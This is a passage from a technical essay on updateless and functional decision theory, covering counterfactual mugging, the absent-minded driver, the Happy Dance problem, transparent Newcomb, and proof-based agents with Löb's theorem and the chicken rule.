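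Paying is worth more when q × $10,000 is greater than $5,050, so q must be above 0.505. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100. The difference of $4,950 is the gain Nesov calculates. Dai doesn't give a threshold, but says that choosing to pay must make a forecast of "pay" more likely by a large enough margin. With his figures, the margin is one percentage point.

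An agent that updates on seeing heads gives the tails world a weight of zero. Paying leaves it with $0 and refusing leaves it with $100, so it refuses however good the predictor is. Timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky had formulated it, also recommended refusing, because it conditions on the agent's beliefs, including its belief about the coin. Yudkowsky wrote under Dai's post that he still didn't know how to handle the problem, and then congratulated Dai on possibly having solved it. Dai credited Nesov with the solution.

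Not everyone will accept that the agent should pay. Before the toss, an agent that understood the deal would want to be the kind that pays, and might sign a contract to make sure of it, but the agent in the story never had that opportunity. A later forum post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, describes a way to understand paying as a commitment that the agent makes retroactively, as of about the time it came into existence. It didn't make the commitment then because no agent can think through every possible commitment that early.

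A critic can object that the agent knows the coin landed heads and is giving away $100 for nothing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz takes a similar position on a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. He considers it rational to take both, because that guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. By the same reasoning, the agent facing the mugger should keep its $100.

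Even under the updateless approach, whether the agent should pay depends on the weights it started with. Caspian, a commenter under Nesov's post, imagines a second predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of p on meeting No-mega and 1 − p on meeting the original predictor, and both forecast perfectly. Being an agent that pays gains it $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and costs it $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that is asked for $100 knows that it hasn't met No-mega, but if it is updateless, it still gives the worlds containing No-mega their original weight.

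### Two readings of "if my program returned Y"

In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai called Yudkowsky's theory "causal" and his own "evidential". To evaluate returning Y, Dai's agent temporarily adopts as an axiom that its program S returns Y, then recomputes its logical uncertainties and expected utility. It may draw any conclusion that the axiom supports. Yudkowsky's agent instead sets the decision node to Y and recomputes only what lies downstream of it.

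The inferential reading, like the causal one, leads to one-boxing when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. The agent assumes that S returns "one-box" and infers that the copy does too, and therefore that the box is full.

The inferential version, though called "evidential", need not tell the agent to avoid smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. An agent that already knows its code and its input gets no further evidence about its genes by supposing one output or another. Yudkowsky thought that combining his theory with Dai's refusal to update might eliminate the difference between the two readings, but he wasn't sure.

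One remaining difference is whether the agent can reason backward from its output to its reasons for choosing it. In Drescher's example of the numbered actions, an agent that supposes it takes action 6 infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7. Dai replied that S isn't programmed to make that inference. To evaluate action 6, it would substitute "return action 6" for S, run the world-program, and find a payoff of 6. He added that this assumes the mathematical intuition subroutine works that way.

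Yudkowsky agreed that an agent might not need a causal graph if it could run the whole universe, apart from itself, as a program. But a real computer is part of the universe, and its transistors exert a gravitational pull on things around them. The agent can't compute that pull exactly until it has computed its own output. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to divide Dai's subroutine into two parts. One would invent a causal graph, a step he admitted was "still magic", and the other would use Pearl's methods to work out the consequences of each output.

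Dai later defended the backward inference. If a very similar agent is about to make the same choice, an agent that supposes it takes action 6 should predict that the other agent will take action 6 too. The first agent can reach that prediction by assuming that action 6 has the highest expected utility. Dai considered this assumption harmless because the agent discards it after making the prediction, and only then calculates the utility of what it predicted.

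This defense works only if the prediction is sensible. While making it, the agent assumes that action 6 is best, but it also knows that action 6 yields 6 and action 7 yields 7. Since the agent wants the highest payoff, these claims contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The agent could validly infer that action 6 yields a million, and discarding the assumption afterward would not correct that prediction.

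The inferential reading is therefore risky for an agent that can prove facts about its own program. Once such an agent has proved that S doesn't return Y, adding the axiom that S does return Y lets it prove anything about Y's payoff. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs avoids this problem only if it gives Y a nonzero probability while deliberating, because otherwise it can't condition on Y.

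The causal reading blocks the inference from the output back to the comparison, but someone must decide in advance what depends on the output. This is difficult even when the agent has the full text of a world-program. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's part of the program might run S itself or S1, a separately written copy of S. Both versions of the world-program give the same payoff for the output S actually returns. They can give different payoffs for outputs S doesn't return, because an agent that changes S's output while holding S1's fixed will calculate that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. To avoid this, the graph must put S and S1 under the same decision node. On the inferential reading, the agent can get the same result by continuing to assume that S and S1 are equivalent when it supposes a different output.

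According to Soares, Dai hoped for a method based on conditioning, using probabilities that reflect the agent's logical uncertainty. Dai did not adopt the causal graphs of functional decision theory.

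## Choosing a policy, a randomized action or a signal

Dai's first design sometimes needs a probability for what the same program would return on a different input in order to evaluate an output. In 2010 Dai described a problem in which this makes the design fail. A predictor copies the agent, tells one copy "1" and the other "2", and asks each to answer A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

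Suppose the agent sees "1" and thinks its program answers A to "2" with probability r. Then:

Value of answering A to "1" = (1 − r) × $10

Value of answering B to "1" = r × $10

When r is 0.5, both answers are worth $5. The agent has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first answer in the alphabet. Its copy has the same program, so it breaks the tie the same way. Both answer A and get nothing.

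Treating the two answers as correlated doesn't help the agent. Suppose it expects the other copy to match its own answer with probability c, whichever answer it gives. A and B are then each worth (1 − c) × $10, so they tie for every value of c. Even if the agent is sure that the other copy will do the opposite, both answers seem to guarantee $10, and the tie-break again makes both copies answer A.

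An agent that was sure it answered A to "1" and B to "2" would see a reason to give each of those answers, and so would win the money. But a designer who installs that belief has already solved the problem for the agent, and a true belief of this kind can also keep the agent from a better result. Suppose the copies instead get $10 each for A on "1" and B on "2", and $20 each for the reverse. An agent that is sure it answers B to "2" will answer A to "1", because answering B would earn nothing. Likewise, if it is sure it answers A to "1", it will answer B to "2". Both beliefs are true, but an agent that holds them never gets the $20.

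### Choosing every answer at once

Dai's repair, which he named UDT1.1, makes the agent choose its answers to all possible inputs together. In McAllister's notation, f is a policy, a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. M(f, E) is the probability that the world-programs have the execution histories E if the agent's program implements f. For every policy it might implement, the agent computes

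EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over E. It picks the policy with the highest value, and only then looks up what that policy returns for the input it has received.

The two copies have four policies to compare:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. The calculation doesn't use the number a copy has seen, so both copies break the tie the same way, say in favor of A for "1" and B for "2". The first copy then answers A and the second answers B. Breaking ties in a fixed order works here, though it made the first design fail, because the copies now choose between policies instead of answers. The agent also no longer needs a probability for its answer to "2", since each policy specifies that answer.

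This relies on both copies having the same program. Two separately written programs might list the policies in different orders. If the first settles on "A for 1, B for 2" and the second on "B for 1, A for 2", each has chosen a winning policy, but both answer A. Dai doubted that reasoning about logical correlation would produce good and fair outcomes among agents with different programs and goals if it couldn't coordinate even two copies of one agent.

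Soares and Fallenstein call this approach policy selection and argue that it outperforms updating on observations whenever the two differ. An agent that selects policies can always choose the one an updating agent would follow, or a better one if updating would rule it out. The argument assumes that the agent values each policy correctly and carries it out without error.

Choosing this way also takes a lot of computation, since ten possible inputs and two possible outputs already give 1,024 policies. *Embedded Agency* raises a deeper difficulty. The agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation the policy covers, but a realistic agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

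### The absent-minded driver

The two copies can give different answers because they see different numbers. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a problem in which the agent may face the same decision twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. A driver on a road with two identical-looking intersections can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0 to him, exiting at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

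If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The driver should therefore continue two times in three, and his expected payoff is 4/3.

The 2/3 is a probability the driver chooses, not a forecast of what he will do. A forecast can be wrong, and he can't set it to whatever value would give the best result. In a forum post called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai shows how a deterministic program can choose the 2/3. His world-program gives the agent a random string as input at each intersection, and the agent returns "exit" for one third of the possible strings and "continue" for the rest. The agent can know this mapping exactly and be uncertain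 only about which string will arrive. It picks 2/3 the way the two copies pick a policy, by comparing it with alternatives that it won't adopt.

Both kinds of probability come up when the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Suppose he believes he continues with probability q. He is certain to reach the first intersection and reaches the second with probability q, so the odds that he is at the first rather than the second are 1 to q. If q is 2/3, he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5.

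Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, works through two ways of continuing from there. In Piccione and Rubinstein's original analysis, the driver can pick a new probability p and use it from now on, but his choice doesn't affect whether he has already passed an intersection. His expected payoff is then

1/(1 + q) × (4p − 3p²) + q/(1 + q) × (4 − 3p),

which is largest when p = (4 − 3q)/6. A driver who set out intending to continue with probability 2/3 now prefers 1/3. His belief and his choice agree only at 4/9, where the trip is worth about 1.19. He knew before leaving that he would reach an intersection, yet reaching one makes him drop his plan for a worse one.

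The game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in a paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. On their analysis the driver controls only his present action and must take his behavior at the other intersection as given. The payoff of continuing with probability p is then

1/(1 + q) × [4p(1 − q) + pq] + q/(1 + q) × [4(1 − p) + p],

and its slope is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which doesn't depend on p. If q is below 2/3, the driver should certainly continue, and if q is above 2/3, he should certainly exit. Either way he would falsify his belief about himself. At exactly 2/3, every value of p is equally good. Aumann and his colleagues therefore require the driver's choice to match his belief, and this gives 2/3 again.

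Without that requirement, the tie is as dangerous as the one between the two copies. A driver who believed q was 2/3 and settled ties by continuing would always continue and get 1, so his belief about q would be false. Dai points out another weakness in the test that Aumann and his colleagues propose. If the driver can't randomize, no choice passes it, even though always continuing is plainly his best plan.

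Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, review these and other replies. Most of the frameworks they discuss lead to exiting with probability 1/3, and one leads to 5/9. They say they are "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox. They also ask why a driver should think that changing his present action has no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances.

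An updateless agent also takes into account that the same computation runs at both intersections, so a different p would also have changed the driver's chance of getting past the first one. It therefore maximizes 4p − 3p² again, without having to work out which intersection it is at.

The driver can still have an opinion about where he is, and it does no harm unless he misuses it. One commenter under Dai's post calculated the driver's expected payoff using 1/(1 + p) as the probability of being at the first intersection. This gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is largest when p is about 0.53. The commenter explained that this formula correctly prices bets offered separately at each intersection but is the wrong thing to maximize. It counts a trip that reaches both intersections twice, although the driver is paid only once. For the same reason, a driver following the best plan values the trip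 at 1.6 when he reaches an intersection, though it was worth 4/3 when he set out.

Beliefs about its own location can lead a causal agent to the best policy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from Newcomb's problem and an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real chooser or a simulation inside the predictor. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 to the opaque box. If it is the real chooser, one-boxing costs $1,000. The causal expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

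Cooper and his colleagues prove that a similar method works for a large class of problems, including many in which nobody runs a literal simulation, provided the other parties' behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behavior can jump, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs about location make the causal agent's choice fit the best policy. Even where the method works, the causal agent may have several stable choices, only one of which is the best policy. They also note that their agent differs from a timeless one because it thinks it controls either the act or the forecast, without knowing which, whereas a timeless agent treats its output as fixing both.

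### Alice's hidden card

A policy can matter because someone else draws conclusions from it, even if they never predict anything in advance. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low.

Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. This gives him a reason to be honest. If he thinks the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p equals b. He is good at working out how Alice thinks, but he sits in another room and can't read her face.

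Alice plays once and sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result. An agent that has updated on seeing the low card can't improve on that, so it shows the card. But if Alice reasons this way, Bob knows that she would have shown a low card, so when she hides her card, he concludes that it is high, just as if she had shown it.

Alice has four policies that don't involve randomizing:

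| Cards Alice shows | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Only the low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Only the high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Both | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If Alice never shows a card, Bob learns nothing from her silence and says 1/2, so she loses a quarter of a dollar each time. Every other policy in the table lets him work out the card. If she shows a low card only half the time, a hidden card is high with probability 2/3, and her average loss rises to a third of a dollar.

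Before the deal, the average of the probabilities Bob will state is 1/2 whatever policy Alice has, because he knows her policy and half the cards are high. Alice pays the square of the probability he states, and the average of the squares is smallest when he always states the same number. Anything that moves his opinion, in either direction, therefore raises her average payment.

When Alice decides whether to show a low card, she has to count the loss she would suffer with a high card if her policy were to show low ones, because Bob interprets her silence by considering what she would have done with a low card. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. By hiding a low card, Alice gives up 25 cents in the actual world to save 75 cents in a world where the card is high. She gives up the money because she wants to keep a secret from someone who understands her,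 not because anyone has offered her a strange deal.

The game also shows why Alice should choose her responses to both cards together. Suppose she has a low card and is certain that she would have shown a high one. Bob will then take silence as a sign of a low card, so she loses nothing now whether she shows the card or hides it, and her average loss over both cards is $0.50 either way. The two options also tie if she has a high card and is certain that she would have shown a low one. If Alice expects to show every card, she therefore sees no advantage in hiding either one alone. Comparing whole policies shows her that hiding both would halve her average loss.

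This analysis depends on how Bob reasons. If he were a poor reasoner who said 1/2 whenever he didn't see a card, Alice would do best to show only low cards, for an average loss of 12.5 cents. To compare policies, she needs an account of how Bob would respond to each, which her probabilities for cards and actions don't provide.

### The Happy Dance problem

The forum post *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits its ideas mainly to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, shows how much those probabilities leave out. An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance or not, and it would rather not, because dancing is embarrassing. Money without a dance is worth $1,000, money with a dance is worth $900, and no money is worth $0. The agent gives these probabilities to what will happen:

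- 0.5 to getting no money
- 0.4 to getting the money and dancing
- 0.1 to getting the money and not dancing

The dance doesn't affect whether the money arrives, so the right policy is obviously not to dance. An agent that updates on seeing the money compares $1,000 for not dancing with $900 for dancing, and doesn't dance. An updateless agent has to evaluate each policy without updating on the money, and it isn't clear what it should condition on.

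One natural attempt is to treat the policy of dancing as the statement "either there is no money, or I dance". Conditioning on this statement removes the 0.1 for money without a dance and scales up the rest, so the probability of money with a dance becomes 0.4/0.9, about 0.444, and the policy is worth $400. Conditioning on the policy of not dancing removes the 0.4 instead. The probability of money without a dance becomes 0.1/0.6, about 0.167, and the policy is worth about $167, so the agent decides to dance.

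The mistake comes from removing only worlds that contain money. Either policy makes money look less likely than it is, and the policy the agent doesn't expect to follow suffers more. The agent's forecast of its own behavior has entered the calculation and decided the result. If d is the agent's probability of dancing when it gets the money, the policies are worth

Dance: $900 × d/(1 + d)

Don't dance: $1,000 × (1 − d)/(2 − d)

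Dancing has the higher value whenever d is above about 0.54. An agent that is certain what it will do prefers that action. If it is certain it will dance, it values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $0. If it is certain it won't, it values dancing at $0 and not dancing at $500.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, had already proposed a way around this. He compared three methods of changing an agent's probabilities as little as possible so that a certain action is sure to follow a certain observation. In his test case, there are two observations and two actions, and each combination has a probability of 1/4. Two of the methods remove the combination of that observation with the other action and share its probability among the remaining three, which lowers the probability of the observation from 1/2 to 1/3. The third moves the whole 1/4 to the required action under the same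 observation, so the observation keeps its probability of 1/2. Garrabrant preferred the third method because choosing an action shouldn't change how likely the observation was.

This method gives the right answer in the Happy Dance problem. The money keeps its probability of 0.5, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500. But the method assumes that a policy can never affect what the agent observes, which is false in a variant of Newcomb's problem.

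### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In this variant the agent can see into both boxes, one of which holds $1,000. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts $1 million in the other box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box if it saw the million in it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the prediction depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. An agent that finds the second box empty takes the $1,000.

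Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. The two policies for a full box are worth:

One-box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

Two-box: (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000

One-boxing is worth more when q is above about 0.50025. But both the causal and the evidential agent two-box after seeing the million, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. The predictor foresees this and leaves them an empty box. If the predictor is perfect, an agent with the two-boxing policy never sees the full box.

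Garrabrant's method fails here, as he recognized. It holds the probability of seeing the million fixed, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000 times that probability. He suggested applying the method to every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head, so that one instance could change what another observes. He found this unsatisfying because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are.

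### Observation counterfactuals

Doing the happy dance resembles one-boxing when a predictor hands out the money to those who would dance. The probabilities in the Happy Dance problem can't distinguish this case from the original. They might describe a coin toss that decides whether the money arrives, and an agent that thinks it is 80% likely to have a dancing policy. They might equally describe a predictor that is 80% accurate, and an agent that thinks either policy is 50% likely. Both arrangements give 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money and a dance, and 0.1 to money without a dance. They differ in what the agent *would* have done in the worlds where no money comes:

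| | Money, would dance | Money, wouldn't dance | No money, would dance | No money, wouldn't dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Predictor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

*The Happy Dance Problem* calls the extra information in the last two columns an "observation counterfactual". This is a statement of what the agent's code would do on a given input, such as "if I saw the money, I would dance". It can be true even in a world where the agent never sees the money. If it is true and the agent does see the money, the agent must dance.

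The agent can now condition on the counterfactual. In the coin-toss case, "would dance" has a total probability of 0.8, and the agent gets the money in half of that probability. Dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450, and by the same method not dancing is worth $500. In the predictor case, "would dance" has a total probability of 0.5, and the agent gets the money in four fifths of that probability. Dancing is worth 0.8 × $900 = $720, while not dancing is worth 0.2 × $1,000 = $200. The agent therefore correctly refuses to dance in the coin-toss case and correctly dances in the predictor case.

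The weakness is that somebody had to fill in the last two columns, and so had to supply the connection between "would dance" and the arrival of the money that the agent needed to evaluate its policy. The post itself calls it "just cheating" to add a variable for the policy and list the probability of everything under each value, because whoever writes the list must already know how to evaluate a policy. It considers observation counterfactuals almost as mysterious, and in the discussion below it the author grants that they beg the question of where the counterfactual information comes from. The same complaint applies to UDT1.1, because M(f, E) is a list of this kind.

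Schwarz makes a related objection to functional decision theory in the transparent-box problem. The agent can see the million, yet it has to consider what the box would contain if its decision rule gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities for that case.

Observation counterfactuals are still useful because they specify what a predictor, or someone like Bob, is responding to, separately from what the agent does. But conditioning on one works only if the agent gives it a nonzero probability. One commenter asked how an updateless agent could assign probability 0.4 to getting the money and dancing when it will presumably never dance. The author called this a serious issue. In the coin-toss case, an agent that knows its own policy gives "would dance" a probability of zero, so the value of dancing is again 0/0.

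The author considered letting the agent choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. It would compare expecting to dance and doing so with expecting not to dance and not doing so, then pick the better outcome. This gives the right answer in the Happy Dance problem, but the agent has to know what would follow from each forecast, including the one it rejects, so it relies on another counterfactual. The comparison could also go wrong if a predictor used a slightly different method to work out the agent's behavior, because choosing a forecast might not change that predictor's conclusion.

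## Agents that prove theorems about their own actions

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced Wei Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" with a search for proofs. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent. Both are programs, and the agent can read the source code of both. The agent chooses by searching for proofs of what each action leads to, which makes it a proof-based agent.

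Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's own program, looks like this:

```
world():
    opaque box = $1,000,000 if agent() is "one-box", else empty
    if agent() is "one-box", pay out the opaque box
    else pay out the opaque box and $1,000
```

The agent works as follows:

```
agent():
    go through all proofs up to a fixed length
    for each proof of "if agent() is A, then world() pays U",
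        write down A and U
    return the A that stands next to the largest U
```

The agent can prove from the text of world() alone that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it one-boxes. It doesn't need to be told where its copies are or how its decision is connected to the forecast. If the predictor ran a separately written program that provably gives the same answers, the agent could prove that too and would still one-box. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that this kind of control is unusual because the world program has no input for the agent's action. The program computes a single fixed number, which the agent affects only because the computation includes the agent.

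### Why false premises can be harmless

The "if" in these proofs is weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Because the agent one-boxes, the sentence "if agent() is 'two-box', then world() pays $1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with $50 million in place of $1,000. An agent that found a proof of the $50 million sentence would two-box.

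Slepnev argues that the agent won't find a proof that two-boxing pays an inflated amount, such as $50 million, because it would act on the proof. It would two-box and receive $1,000, so the proof system would have proved a false statement about a computation that anyone can run, which a consistent system can't do. A proof that two-boxing pays too little, such as nothing, can't exist in a consistent system either. Combined with the correct proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, it would show that the agent doesn't two-box. A few more lines would then prove that two-boxing pays $50 million, and the agent would two-box.

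This protection works only if the agent keeps searching after it finds its first proofs and the length limit leaves room for the correct proofs and the extra lines. A commenter under Slepnev's post also pointed out that the agent makes only one of its premises true, the one about the action it takes. The argument shows that this action has the value the agent proved for it, but doesn't show in the same sense what value the other actions would have had.

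### How an agent proves its way to the $5

An agent that acts on the first suitable proof can reason its way to the worse action because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove the sentence "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove S itself. The system can therefore prove this guarantee only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

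*Embedded Agency* applies the theorem to the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. In the following program, "taking the $5 pays x" means "if agent() takes the $5, then world() pays x", with "if" in the same weak sense as before.

```
world():
    pay the value of the bill that agent() takes

agent():
    spend a long time looking for a proof of
        "taking the $5 pays x, and taking the $10 pays y"
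        in which x is larger than y
    if there is one, take the $5
    else take the $10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better, so the design seems cautious. Let S be the sentence "taking the $5 pays 5, and taking the $10 pays 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within the agent's reach.
2. The agent's search then succeeds, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
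4. The agent doesn't take the $10. The second half of S is therefore true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the proof system can reproduce them. It proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

(Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. A version for bounded searches covers this agent, provided that it searches for long enough.)

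Every step is valid, and S is true. The agent gets 5 for taking the $5, and "taking the $10 pays 0" is true because the agent never takes the $10. The system can also prove that taking the $10 pays 10. The two statements about the $10 don't contradict each other, but together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is correct.

A conclusion of this kind is a spurious counterfactual. It is formally valid, but it holds only because the agent doesn't take the action in question, and it misleads the agent about that action. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes it more certain that the agent will find a proof of the conclusion. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent gets the $5 it expected.

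*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013) explains which agents are vulnerable. An agent that only wants to reach a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7, is safe. It needs only one proof that if it takes some action, it will reach the goal. Once it takes that action, it must reach the goal unless the proof system has proved something false. An agent is vulnerable when it compares the action it takes with one it doesn't take, even if it departs from a fallback option only when it can prove that another option is better. The agent above works this way, with the $10 as its fallback.

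### Valid proofs from a bad source

The fallback makes that agent treat its actions differently, because it looks only for reasons to take the $5. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that treats its actions alike but gets its proofs from another program. Action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. The agent checks whether the proof it receives is valid and shows that some action pays a certain amount while no other action pays more. If so, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do on its own.

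The supplying program searches for a proof of the sentence "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5". If it finds a proof, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The claim about other actions is then true because the agent takes none of them. So the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent checks the proof, finds no error and gets 5 less than it could have.

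Checking that proofs are valid doesn't protect an agent from whoever selects them. In *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*, Nesov attributes the danger to how selective the searcher is. A normal searcher accepts any proof it finds, but the malicious one rejects the natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one.

The same thing can happen without malice. Suppose the agent searches on its own, checks shorter proofs first, and acts as soon as it has a value for each action. With the two bills it takes the $10, because the correct proofs are very short. Now suppose the world program runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The correct proof has to follow that calculation and becomes longer, while the spurious proof can skip it and stays about the same length. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter and the agent finds it first.

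Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the better action because of a spurious proof. An observer who saw only the agent's choices would have no reason to suspect its reasoning.

### The chicken rule

Nesov proposed a remedy in 2011, which Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds into a new agent:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action immediately.
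2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves it has. If some action has no provable payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would take it, making the proven statement false. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such proof exists and the agent never has to act on the rule.

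The rule still changes what the system can prove. The system proves from the text of the world program that taking the $10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, it could conclude that the agent doesn't take the $10, which a sound system can't prove under this rule. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff, the intended one. The rule also makes step 2 fail in the derivation of the $5 choice. If S had a proof, the system could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent would take it, and S would be false.

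Slepnev's agent also has no limit on the length of proofs. He disliked the limit in his earlier design because it was a "magic constant" that nothing in the problem determined. No ordinary program can finish checking infinitely many proofs, so the new agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops only if a proof exists, so the oracle can tell the agent whether the sentence is provable. Nobody could build this agent, but it defines the best action relative to a proof system. Whenever the system proves that one action is best, the agent takes it.

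The agent can't prove in advance what it will do, although an outsider who trusts the proof system can prove that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent can't follow the same argument, because the argument assumes that the agent's proof system is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. The agent can therefore compare its actions without finding a proof that rules one of them out.

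Soares and Fallenstein get a similar effect without a separate rule. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether some policy provably leads to each one, and adopts the first policy that does. If the system could prove that the agent doesn't adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, since a false premise implies anything. The agent would then adopt that policy, contradicting the first proof. The one harmless exception occurs when the first policy the agent checks really does lead to the best outcome. The agent then adopts it at once, and the system can prove that it rejects the others.

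This only works when the agent evaluates its own options. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a program that always outputs "Low", although "Medium" would pay more and "High" the most. The system easily proves that the program doesn't output "Medium", and hence that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, so the procedure can select "Medium" as the program's best option. Nothing stops the system from finding this proof, because the program doesn't react to it. Slepnev had already warned that his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself and would "fail miserably" for an agent reasoning about somebody else.

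Proving the right payoffs also doesn't ensure a good result against other players. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent simulates her, proves that she writes 9, and writes 1. She bases her choice on a general idea of how the agent thinks, without running its program, so the agent treats her 9 as given in its proofs.

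### What the search order decides

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, works out exactly when an agent without the chicken rule goes wrong. The result assumes that there are finitely many actions, that the payoff depends only on which one the agent takes, and that the real payoff of every action is provable. The agent has a halting oracle for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For each action, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the action later on its list. The order in which it checks payoffs is part of its program, so proofs can use it.

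Under these assumptions, the agent records either the real payoff of an action or the first payoff it checks for that action. If it records something other than the real payoff, the system has proved two different payoffs for the same action, so it can prove that the agent doesn't take the action. Every payoff for that action is then provable, so the agent records the first one it checks.

The theorem says that the real payoffs and the first-checked payoffs fully determine the choice. With two actions, the worse one wins if its real payoff and its first-checked payoff both beat the first-checked payoff of the better action. Otherwise the better action wins. With more actions, this test between pairs always leaves exactly one action undefeated, and the agent takes it. For the two bills, with the $10 later on the list, some of the possibilities are:

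| First payoff checked for the $5 | First payoff checked for the $10 | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The bills, the payoffs and the logic are the same in every row. Only the order of the search differs.

Benson-Tilsen then asks which orders are safe for a designer who knows the possible payoffs but not which action leads to which. Consider the action with the lowest first-checked payoff, and suppose that a higher payoff is possible. If another action has that higher payoff, the agent would choose it even if the first action's real payoff were far higher. The only safe order therefore checks the highest possible payoff first for every action. An action that the system refutes then gets the highest possible score, which favors taking it, just as the chicken rule would require. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken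 is the only way to guarantee the best choice. The proof covers only agents built to this design, so a different kind of agent might still choose well without the rule.

### Searching without an oracle

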